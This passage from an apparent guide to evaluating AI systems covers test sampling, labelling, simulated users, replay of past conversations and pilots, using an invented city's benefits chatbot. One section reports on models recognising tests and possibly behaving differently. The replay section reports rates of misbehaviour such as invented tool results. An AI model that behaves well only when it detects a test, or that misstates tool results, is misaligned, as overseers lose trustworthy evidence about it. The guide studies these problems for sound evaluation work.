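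Benchmarks can differ from real use even more than public conversations do. Liu and colleagues also compared roughly 6,000 real climate questions, from three sources, with a leading climate benchmark whose questions a language model had written from textbooks. About 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, some 40 percentage points more than among the real questions. Real users more often wanted advice or help with a piece of writing. They also often asked about climate policy and the move to cleaner energy, which the benchmark barely covered because it focused on atmospheric science. The same differences in the kinds of question and answer appeared within atmospheric science alone. This is one benchmark in one field, and a model did most of the labelling, but the gaps are probably too large to be explained by labelling errors.

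The pattern looks similar for agents. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management work is 88% digital, yet it accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work accounted for 0.3%. They suspect that the benchmarks favor programming because its tasks are easy to specify and check. Employment share is a debatable standard, because a company that wants a coding agent should test it on code. But a benefits office may find little suitable material to borrow.

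### Scarce records and synthetic cases

Organisations often find less data of their own for testing than they expected. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which informed IMDA's Starter Kit, specialist firms tested 17 real applications. The AI Verify Foundation, the IMDA subsidiary that helped run the pilot, reports that 13 of the 17 participants had serious trouble finding or generating relevant test data. No other difficulty affected more than five. Most participants had few historical records. Changi General Hospital had records for a tool that summarises medical reports, but people had to annotate them afresh before automated tests could use them. The pilot could not use live data from the applications, and the foundation warns that some applications do not keep detailed enough logs to provide it later. A team that expects to build a second version should therefore decide what to log before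 it releases the first.

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases, many of them synthetic. The foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is better evidence of what testers found difficult than of whether their datasets were good.

IMDA's Starter Kit has four tests of a good dataset, which the invented city could apply as follows.

- **Purpose:** the cases match the real task. The city needs residents' questions in free text.
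- **Coverage:** the cases span the topics (breadth) and the levels of difficulty or harm (depth). The city needs each benefit, and both simple and tangled versions of a dispute.
- **Interaction:** the cases reflect the different ways in which people use the product. Some residents hint at a problem without stating it, some are new to chatbots, and a few are malicious.
- **Size:** at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the risk is higher.

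The last test has enough cases to find problems but too few to measure them precisely. With 40 cases, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. A dataset can also include every kind of enquiry but in the wrong proportions, which makes its average score misleading.

Where records are scarce, IMDA suggests generating a synthetic dataset from a smaller set of seed cases. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to have experts check the synthetic cases and to compare them with real user logs and known edge cases. The comparison matters because synthetic cases are limited by their source. For example, one firm in the pilot had a model write questions from the document a road safety chatbot used for its answers. This is quick, but the document will normally contain the answers to those questions. Residents also ask about things the benefit rules do not cover, and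 an assistant that invents answers to those questions could pass a test made entirely from the rules.

Synthetic cases are most useful for rare but critical situations, and the British framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* uses them this way. It pairs them with a checklist of scenarios, such as every region of the country and every major category of enquiry in last year's records. The invented city should report its results on synthetic cases separately, because nobody knows how often such enquiries occur and therefore how much weight to give them in an average. Twenty variations on one seed case give much less information than twenty separate enquiries, because an assistant that misunderstands the seed will probably fail most of the variations.

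### Drawing cases from each user group

A user group should have its own sample if the system may perform differently for it, or if mistakes would do its members more harm. Each enquiry is counted in only one group, so the plan needs a rule for enquiries that fit several. For example, the invented city could count a Polish speaker with no money for food as a person in crisis, because mistakes do the most harm in that group. The city can still break down the results by age or disability afterwards, but those results will be less precise if it did not design the sample for them.

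Within each group, software should pick the cases at random, because people who choose by hand tend to take the interesting ones. The cases should come from a full year of records, so that the sample includes the weeks after a change in benefit rates.

The smallest group is the hardest to find. If the phone staff did not record which callers were in crisis, the city would have to read about 7,500 randomly chosen calls to find 150 crisis calls. A keyword search would be much quicker, but it would find the callers who said "suicide" and miss those who said they couldn't go on. The assistant's own filter would probably catch the explicit calls too, so the test would consist of the easy cases. A reasonable compromise is to search with broad terms and add a random sample of the calls the search did not select.

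The next decision is how many cases to draw from each group. Suppose the invented city can afford 1,000. The obvious choice is a proportional sample, which would contain 700 routine enquiries, 200 disputed claims, 80 enquiries in other languages and only 20 from people in crisis. The margin of error for a group's score is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the score as a proportion and *n* is the number of cases. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval, meaning that if the city repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. For a score of 70% on 20 cases, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 20 points. The true figure could plausibly be 50% or 90%. (The formula is rough for so few cases, but a better one still gives a range from 48% to 85%.)

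The alternative is to oversample the small groups, giving them a larger share of the test cases than their share of enquiries. The table compares a proportional sample with one of 400, 250, 200 and 150 cases, assuming that the assistant gets the same scores in both.

| User group | Share of enquiries | Score | Proportional sample | Margin (points) | Oversampled | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
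| Routine | 70% | 94% | 700 | 1.8 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Disputed claims | 20% | 86% | 200 | 4.8 | 250 | 4.3 |
| Not in English | 8% | 80% | 80 | 8.8 | 200 | 5.5 |
| People in crisis | 2% | 70% | 20 | 20.1 | 150 | 7.3 |

Oversampling cuts the margin for people in crisis from about 20 points to about 7. It also makes the raw average wrong. The assistant answered 376 + 215 + 160 + 105 = 856 of the 1,000 cases correctly, or 85.6%, but people in crisis make up 15% of this sample and only 2% of real enquiries. To correct for this, the city weights each group's score by its real share:

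overall score = sum of (share × group score)

= 0.70 × 94 + 0.20 × 86 + 0.08 × 80 + 0.02 × 70 = 90.8%

The margin for the weighted score combines the uncertainty of the four groups:

margin = 1.96 × √(sum of share² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.9 points

Here *p* and *n* are each group's own score and number of cases. The raw score of 85.6% would make the assistant look worse than the phone staff, who score 88%, but the correct score of 90.8% puts it ahead. Oversampling reduces the city's overall precision only slightly, since the proportional sample would have had a margin of 1.8 points. It still leaves too few cases to rule out rare failures, which need a separate calculation.

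These margins cover only the chance variation from sampling cases. They assume that the grading is correct and that the cases are independent, so five wordings of one enquiry count as one case.

Weighting can correct the proportions of groups in the sample, but it can't account for people the sampling frame left out or make up for wrong labels. It also can't fix an unrepresentative sample within a group. If the 150 crisis cases all come from callers who stated their problem plainly, the 70% is too high, and multiplying it by 0.02 doesn't correct the error.

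The shares may also be wrong, because they come from the old service. Suppose the chat assistant attracts a more difficult mix, with 50% routine enquiries, 30% disputed claims, 15% enquiries in other languages and 5% from people in crisis. With the same group scores, its overall score would fall from 90.8% to 88.3%. The assistant might still do better than the staff, who would probably also score lower with that mix, but the city could no longer promise residents the higher figure. Reporting the four group scores next to the average lets anyone recalculate it when the real mix is known.

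### Labels and the Epic sepsis model

For each case, experts have to write down the right answer, or the points that a right answer must contain. In the invented city, they should work from the benefit rules without looking at the answers staff gave. Staff answered every recorded enquiry, and using their answers as the key would save weeks of work, but 12% of them are wrong. A perfect assistant would therefore score 88%, while one that reproduced every staff mistake would score 100%. The experts should also use the rules now in force, since last year's correct answer may no longer be correct.

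A well-known case from medicine shows what can happen when labels depend on what the staff did. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American patient-records software company, released the Epic Sepsis Model to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula rather than a language model. It calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

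Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Singh et al., 2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 stays in the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert level examined, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised an alert for 18% of all stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics, the patients for whom an alert could have been most useful. Doctors would have had to examine eight patients with alerts to find one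 with sepsis.

Much of the gap came from the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. A hospital that read only the headline figure would not have known how much it depended on the definition.

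Results also varied between hospitals, so labels were not the whole explanation. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three independent studies of this first version and got an AUC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with a wider range, from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Epic's figures may have been achievable in some places, but they were a poor guide to how the model would perform at any particular hospital.

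Epic has since replaced the model with version 2, released in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trains the new version on each hospital's own data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's new figures, while the old version's was between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same systems. The improvement followed changes to the things critics had complained about.

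The right alert threshold still differs between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Even at those settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

The new test also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because version 2 is unreliable in that hour without one. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers' definition of sepsis also depended on tests and antibiotics that clinicians had ordered, so it missed anyone whose sepsis nobody treated. Wong and colleagues state both limits, and a hospital can allow for them. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, according to Epic.

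### Personal data, overlap and the lock

Real enquiries about benefits contain names, claim numbers, illnesses and debts. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to anonymise data early, so the invented city should do at least a first pass before outside experts label anything. Deleting details can change the right answer to an enquiry. For example, removing the date of a decision also removes the appeal deadline. Replacing details consistently works better, for instance by moving every date in an enquiry by the same number of weeks. An expert should then confirm that the answer still holds. Small groups need extra care, because a rare language combined with a district and a family size may identify one household.

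The next check is for contamination, where test cases or their answers are in the data used to build the system. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) recommends keeping the questions private and also testing with reworded versions.

Private phone records are unlikely to have been in a model's training data, but cases from the city's published question-and-answer pages, public forums or a downloaded collection are more likely to have been. Test cases can also leak in less obvious ways. A developer may have pasted a memorable enquiry into the assistant's instructions as an example, or one resident may have called three times about the same dispute, with one call ending up in the development set and another in the locked test set. The team should therefore put all of a resident's enquiries in the same set, then search the instructions, the development set and any tuning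 data for long runs of words that also appear in the test cases and for close paraphrases of them.

The city usually can't search the supplier's training data. For test cases from public sources, it can instead change the wording and the facts, such as dates and amounts, and check whether accuracy falls. A clear drop suggests that the model relied on memorized answers rather than reasoning, although the changed cases may just be harder. The benefit rules don't count as contamination, because the assistant is supposed to have them.

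Finally, somebody outside the development team locks the set. This person stores it where the developers have no access, records a dated checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and logs every time someone opens it. If the assistant sends each test enquiry to a model on the supplier's computers, the supplier receives the whole set, so the contract should forbid the supplier to keep the enquiries or train on them. The city should also draw and lock a second set at the same time, for a retest if the assistant fails and the team has to repair it.

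### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, much of this will become a legal duty for high-risk AI systems in December 2027 at the earliest. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in 2026, requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. It must also reflect the place and setting of use, as far as the purpose requires.

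Article 10 also requires providers' data management to cover where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, how the data is labelled and cleaned, and what it is assumed to measure. Providers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases.

If the invented city's assistant counted as high-risk, the city could fill gaps in its phone records with enquiries from charities, because several datasets together may meet the quality requirements. Where developing a system involves no training of models, the requirements apply only to the test data. That may well describe a city that builds its assistant around a bought model, but the supplier did train that model, so the city should get legal advice before relying on this rule.

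The law sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". Technical standards are meant to make such terms more precise, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the others still in development. Until those are published, providers will have to justify their own choices. They could start with a written list of the people the sampling frame leaves out, because Article 10 requires them to identify relevant gaps in their data and work out how to address them.

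## Testing with simulated users, past conversations and real people

A well-chosen set of test enquiries can show whether the assistant answers a given message correctly, but residents decide what to write, how to follow up and what to do with the answer. Suppose a resident asks "can I still appeal?" and the assistant asks for the date of the decision. The resident gives the date the letter arrived instead, and the assistant works out the deadline from that. The resident then appeals too late, even though each of the assistant's messages would pass a test on its own.

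Four methods cover different amounts of such a conversation.

| Method | Cost | Realism | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Low once experts have labelled the cases | Real wording, if the cases come from records, but usually a single message | Whether the answer to a given message is right |
| Simulated users | Low per conversation, plus the work of checking the simulator | Whole conversations, but a model plays the user | Faults that appear only after several messages |
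| Replayed conversations | Low per conversation once logs and software exist | Real messages up to the point of replay | How often a new version's next answer will go wrong |
| Pilots and randomised trials | High in staff time and weeks of delay | Real people who decide for themselves | What people understand and do, and, in a trial, whether the assistant made the difference |

### The medical decision study

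*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study led from the University of Oxford, tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a health problem. It shows how much the results of these methods can differ. The study first appeared in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient in up to two scenarios each, and assigned them at random to one of four arms. In three arms, participants used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). In the fourth,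 the control group, they used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each arm. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

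Information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, probably because people had left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The user added more later in only seven of those 16. People also had trouble using the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

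In one pair of conversations, two people described symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about.

The researchers also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and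 choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success in a scenario only weakly predicted whether people would choose the right course of action, and it did not predict whether people would name a relevant condition.

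Some of the gap between the models alone and the people using them comes from the study's design. The models read a description written by doctors, while the participants had to put it into their own words. The participants were also role-playing, without a patient's pain or fear. Bean and colleagues registered their plan for the human study in advance, but added the exam questions and simulated patients later and tried only one simulator.

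The data is from autumn 2024 and all three models are long out of date, so the percentages don't show how people would do with a current model, which may well ask better questions. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users. Earlier research they cite found a similar problem among professionals. Radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. The study's lesson about test methods still holds, because a team that relied on the exam or the simulated patients would have been badly wrong about its users.

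Testing with people can also cost less than expected. Each of the 1,298 participants received £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, although the doctors' time and the software cost extra. The invented city could pay a few hundred residents to act out benefit problems with the assistant, then ask them what they would do next and by what date.

### Simulated users

To simulate a user, a tester gives a model a role, some facts and a goal, and lets it talk to the AI system until it reaches the goal or a message limit. For the invented city, the instructions might describe a 58-year-old man whose housing benefit has stopped. He has a letter dated 3 March and doesn't know that appeals have a deadline. The instructions would also tell the model to mention the date only if the assistant asks. A grader then scores the whole conversation.

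Simulated conversations are useful for finding faults because a team can run thousands overnight and repeat them after every repair. They can also cover situations that would be dangerous with real people. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes several such tests in Singapore's assurance pilot. Guardrails AI simulated a large number of conversations with Changi Airport's virtual assistant to look for invented facts, toxic content and needless refusals. Resaro deliberately damaged 100 ordinary queries, for example by removing values or adding numerical errors. People still had to think up the scenarios, and the models only produced more versions of them. The invented city could damage dates and claim numbers in the same way.

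If the system fails with a simulated user, that is good evidence of a fault, as long as a real person might plausibly have written the same messages. Success is much weaker evidence that the system works, because a model playing a confused resident tends to write more clearly than a real one, so the city should not publish a success rate from simulated users. If it has also tested some scenarios with real residents, it can check whether the simulated users struggle with the same ones, and change the simulator if they don't.

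The test environment has to be realistic too. Singapore AISI recommends that testers reach the system the way users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, but isolate it from live services. Without that isolation, a simulated resident's request for help could end up in the real staff queue.

### Replaying past conversations

An organisation with a system already in use can start from that system's real conversations. OpenAI published an early form of this method in December 2025, then piloted it in the release review of GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method, which has five steps.

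1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any important ones to the list of known kinds.
4. Have a model grader check each answer for every kind on the list. The share of answers with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
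5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

The OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
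| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, replay correctly predicted that the problem would triple. In the last, it predicted a fall, but the rate rose to 21 times the forecast. Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied, so a true rate of 10 would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15.

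The comparison with simpler methods is mixed. OpenAI's existing safety tests use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Among 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. It did better on 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by that much, and worse on most of the others. So replay is most useful when behaviour changes, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change. (The team also revised its forecasts after the release, though before anyone on it had looked at the results.)

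Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Williams and colleagues established this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates but sometimes didn't. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The invented city would face a similar problem with its lookup tool. If a resident asked about a claim in May and the city replays the conversation in September, the tool has to return the status from May.

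For agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task, OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools. To make the results realistic, this model can consult the original conversation, a copy of the files as they were at the time, and records of past tool results. A model acting as judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these sources and 11.6% when it did not. A perfect imitation would score 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with a newer model, Astra. Monitoring software flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of its predecessor's. These simulated runs were less convincing than the earlier ones, with a score of 42.6%.

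Privacy rules restrict which conversations OpenAI can replay. For the ChatGPT study, it used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models, and automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details. It excluded temporary chats, business customers on its Enterprise plan and traffic from other companies' software. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The forecasts therefore apply only to the conversations that remain, and people who opt out may well ask more sensitive questions. OpenAI publishes only aggregate figures, and the privacy rules prevent outsiders from checking the results against the private data.

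Outside evaluators can replay public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main paper, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data, which is surprisingly good for conversations that old. But short chats from 2023 contain little that resembles an agent's work, and errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

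Even with the best data, replaying past conversations has two limits. It usually tests a single answer, so it can't show how a person would have reacted to that answer. It also can't measure failures below a certain frequency, which OpenAI puts at about one in 200,000 messages in its experiments.

The invented city has no conversations to replay before the first release. Its phone transcripts are only a partial substitute, because everything callers say after their first question is a response to a member of staff. If the city clearly tells residents how it will use their conversations, it could start collecting them during its pilot and replay them whenever the supplier changes the model.

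### When a model can recognise a test

If a model can distinguish a test from real use and behaves differently in the two, a good test result may show only that the model behaves well when it detects a test. Test cases therefore have to look like real use. Adding more cases of the same kind won't help, because they contain the same clues.

Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file with a typical test name. The model was asked to look for tests, so the result doesn't show whether it would notice them unprompted or act differently if it did. However, OpenAI reports elsewhere that models' awareness of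 being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

Replaying past conversations makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested, but some still do. In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. Apollo Research tested Astra in artificial scenarios and found such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model could reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

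Signs that a conversation is a test affect some measures less than others. They can't help a model recall a benefit rule it hasn't learned, but they might lead it to follow its instructions more carefully or hand a difficult case to staff sooner. The invented city can easily remove the most obvious signs. It should use residents' own wording, send the messages through the normal chat window, and avoid test accounts with names like "Test User 14" or claim numbers made of zeros.

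### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA pilot tested the same applications in several ways. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks. Each task was a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. Discussing television series without revealing the plot represented protecting confidential information, planning meals represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and planning travel represented the risk of confident false statements.

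NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to reveal an ending. In field testing, people received an ordinary goal, such as planning a meal that fitted their diet, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Trained annotators separately assessed 508 of the conversations.

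NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. The scores aren't comparable across applications, because each application has a different task.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

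Each application got its worst score at a different level, so dropping any one of the three levels would have made one application look safer. The fixed prompts were the mildest test for the first two applications, but they gave the meal planner by far its worst score. That list had only eight prompts, and the television task had three. With so few, a handful of bad answers can decide the result, so the scores are more useful as an illustration of the design than as findings about the products.

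The people who used the applications also disagreed with the annotators. In field testing, the meal planner's risk score was 2.03 based on the users' answers and 3.56 based on the annotators' labels. The television application's score was 5.00 based on the users' answers and 3.58 based on the annotators' labels. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor substitute for expert grading, although it may reveal problems that the experts don't see. Expert grading is also difficult. In 111 of the 741 judgements in the uncalibrated data, the annotators could not determine whether the application had broken its rules.

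### Matching the method to the stakes

The right combination depends mainly on what happens after a wrong answer, and on whether anyone is likely to notice it first.

| Situation | Example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice errors easily and can undo them | Suggested headings for internal memos | Fixed questions and a short trial by staff |
| A person checks every output | Draft letters to residents | Fixed questions, and an exercise in which staff look for planted errors |
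| Members of the public act on the answer alone | The invented benefits assistant | Fixed questions, simulated users, red teaming, a test with paid residents and a supervised pilot |
| An error could cost a life | Medical triage | All of these, followed by a randomised trial |
| A new version replaces one already in use | A change of model | Fixed questions and replay, plus tests with people if the way users interact with it changes |

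Fixed questions appear in every row because they are cheap and repeatable, and experts can agree on the answers beforehand. The planted errors in the second row test the human check, which the radiologists' results suggest may be weaker than it looks. Bean and colleagues recommend starting with scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only when those go well. This order also protects participants.

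### A two-week pilot for the invented city

After the tests with simulated users and paid residents, the invented city runs a two-week pilot with real enquiries. Residents who agree to take part write to the assistant, but a trained member of staff reads every draft answer and corrects it if necessary before it goes out. The system stores both the draft and the version sent. If the pilot takes a tenth of all enquiries, staff will have about 2,300 answers to check. At five minutes each, this takes about 190 hours, which is work for two to three full-time staff over the two weeks.

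When the filter flags a message as coming from someone in crisis, a member of staff answers it, and the system stores the assistant's draft reply without sending it. Experts later read all of these drafts. Staff also read every other conversation, so they can catch the people in crisis whom the filter missed. This gives the city its first evidence of how well the filter works on real messages.

Busy staff may approve plausible but wrong drafts, so the city should not use their corrections as its only measure of quality. Experts also grade a random sample of drafts without seeing what the staff did with them. At the end of each conversation, the resident says what they will do next and by when. If the resident gives the wrong date after receiving correct advice, the assistant has a problem that grading its answers would not reveal.

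The pilot can't show whether the assistant works better than the phone staff, because staff correct its answers before residents receive them. A fair comparison requires a limited release without that check. The pilot also covers only volunteers, during office hours, in two weeks of the year. If the usual 2% are in crisis, it would include about 47 such people, which is enough to reveal a common fault in how the assistant treats them but far too few to rule out a rare one.

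The pilot should finish before anyone opens the locked test set, because the team will want to fix the problems found in the pilot. The team adds the conversations it uses for those fixes to the development set. With the residents' permission, the city keeps the rest to replay with the next version.

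## Setting the number of cases and the pass mark

Before anyone opens the locked test set, the invented city has to decide how many cases it needs and what score is good enough. Each decision depends on the other. The phone staff are right 88% of the time, so a test too small to distinguish 88% from 82% can't show whether the assistant is better than they are.

### The precision of a score

The usual 95% interval for a score is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), the margin of error that the city calculated for its user groups. The table applies this formula to a system that gets 90% of cases right, using some of the test sizes that IMDA suggests and two larger ones.

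| Cases | Margin (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.7 | 79.3% to 100.7% |
| 50 | 8.3 | 81.7% to 98.3% |
| 200 | 4.2 | 85.8% to 94.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 88.1% to 91.9% |
| 3,500 | 1.0 | 89.0% to 91.0% |

With 200 cases, the confidence interval around a score of 90% still includes the staff's 88%, so that score would not show that the assistant is better. Establishing a two-point lead takes more than 860 cases. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

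The upper limit of 100.7% in the first row is impossible, and the formula has worse problems with small samples. If a system gets 20 out of 20 cases right, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the city could be certain that the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested the formula on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that always stays between 0% and 100%. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

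Common statistical software includes both, so there is little reason to use the simple formula for a real decision. It is easier to work through by hand, though, and the difference is small for the invented city's user groups. The Wilson interval for people in crisis is 62.2% to 76.8%, about half a point lower at each end than the simple interval.

### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

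The formula treats the test cases as a random sample from a much larger set of possible enquiries. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls accuracy across that larger set "generalized accuracy", and distinguishes it from "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals. If a system always gave the same answer to the same question, one run would reveal its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain because the test might happen to contain easy questions. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks, and NIST's summary of the report, also titled *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, shows the intervals for one benchmark.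 Those for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that its new model beats the old one on a benchmark without having good evidence that it would do better on new questions of the same kind.

The invented city needs generalized accuracy because it wants to know about next month's enquiries. The simple formula gives a valid interval for this if the sample is random. The report also demonstrates a regression model that estimates each question's difficulty. This can narrow the interval, but it requires more assumptions. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question, which an average hides. The tested models scored about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set of logic puzzles. On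 the tables, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, while on the puzzles their answers to the same question varied more from run to run.

### Repeated runs and related cases

The invented city plans to run each enquiry several times, but each enquiry still counts as one case. Running the 150 enquiries from people in crisis five times each produces 750 answers. Entering 750 in the formula gives a margin of 3.3 points instead of 7.3, which is too small because the answers come from only 150 enquiries.

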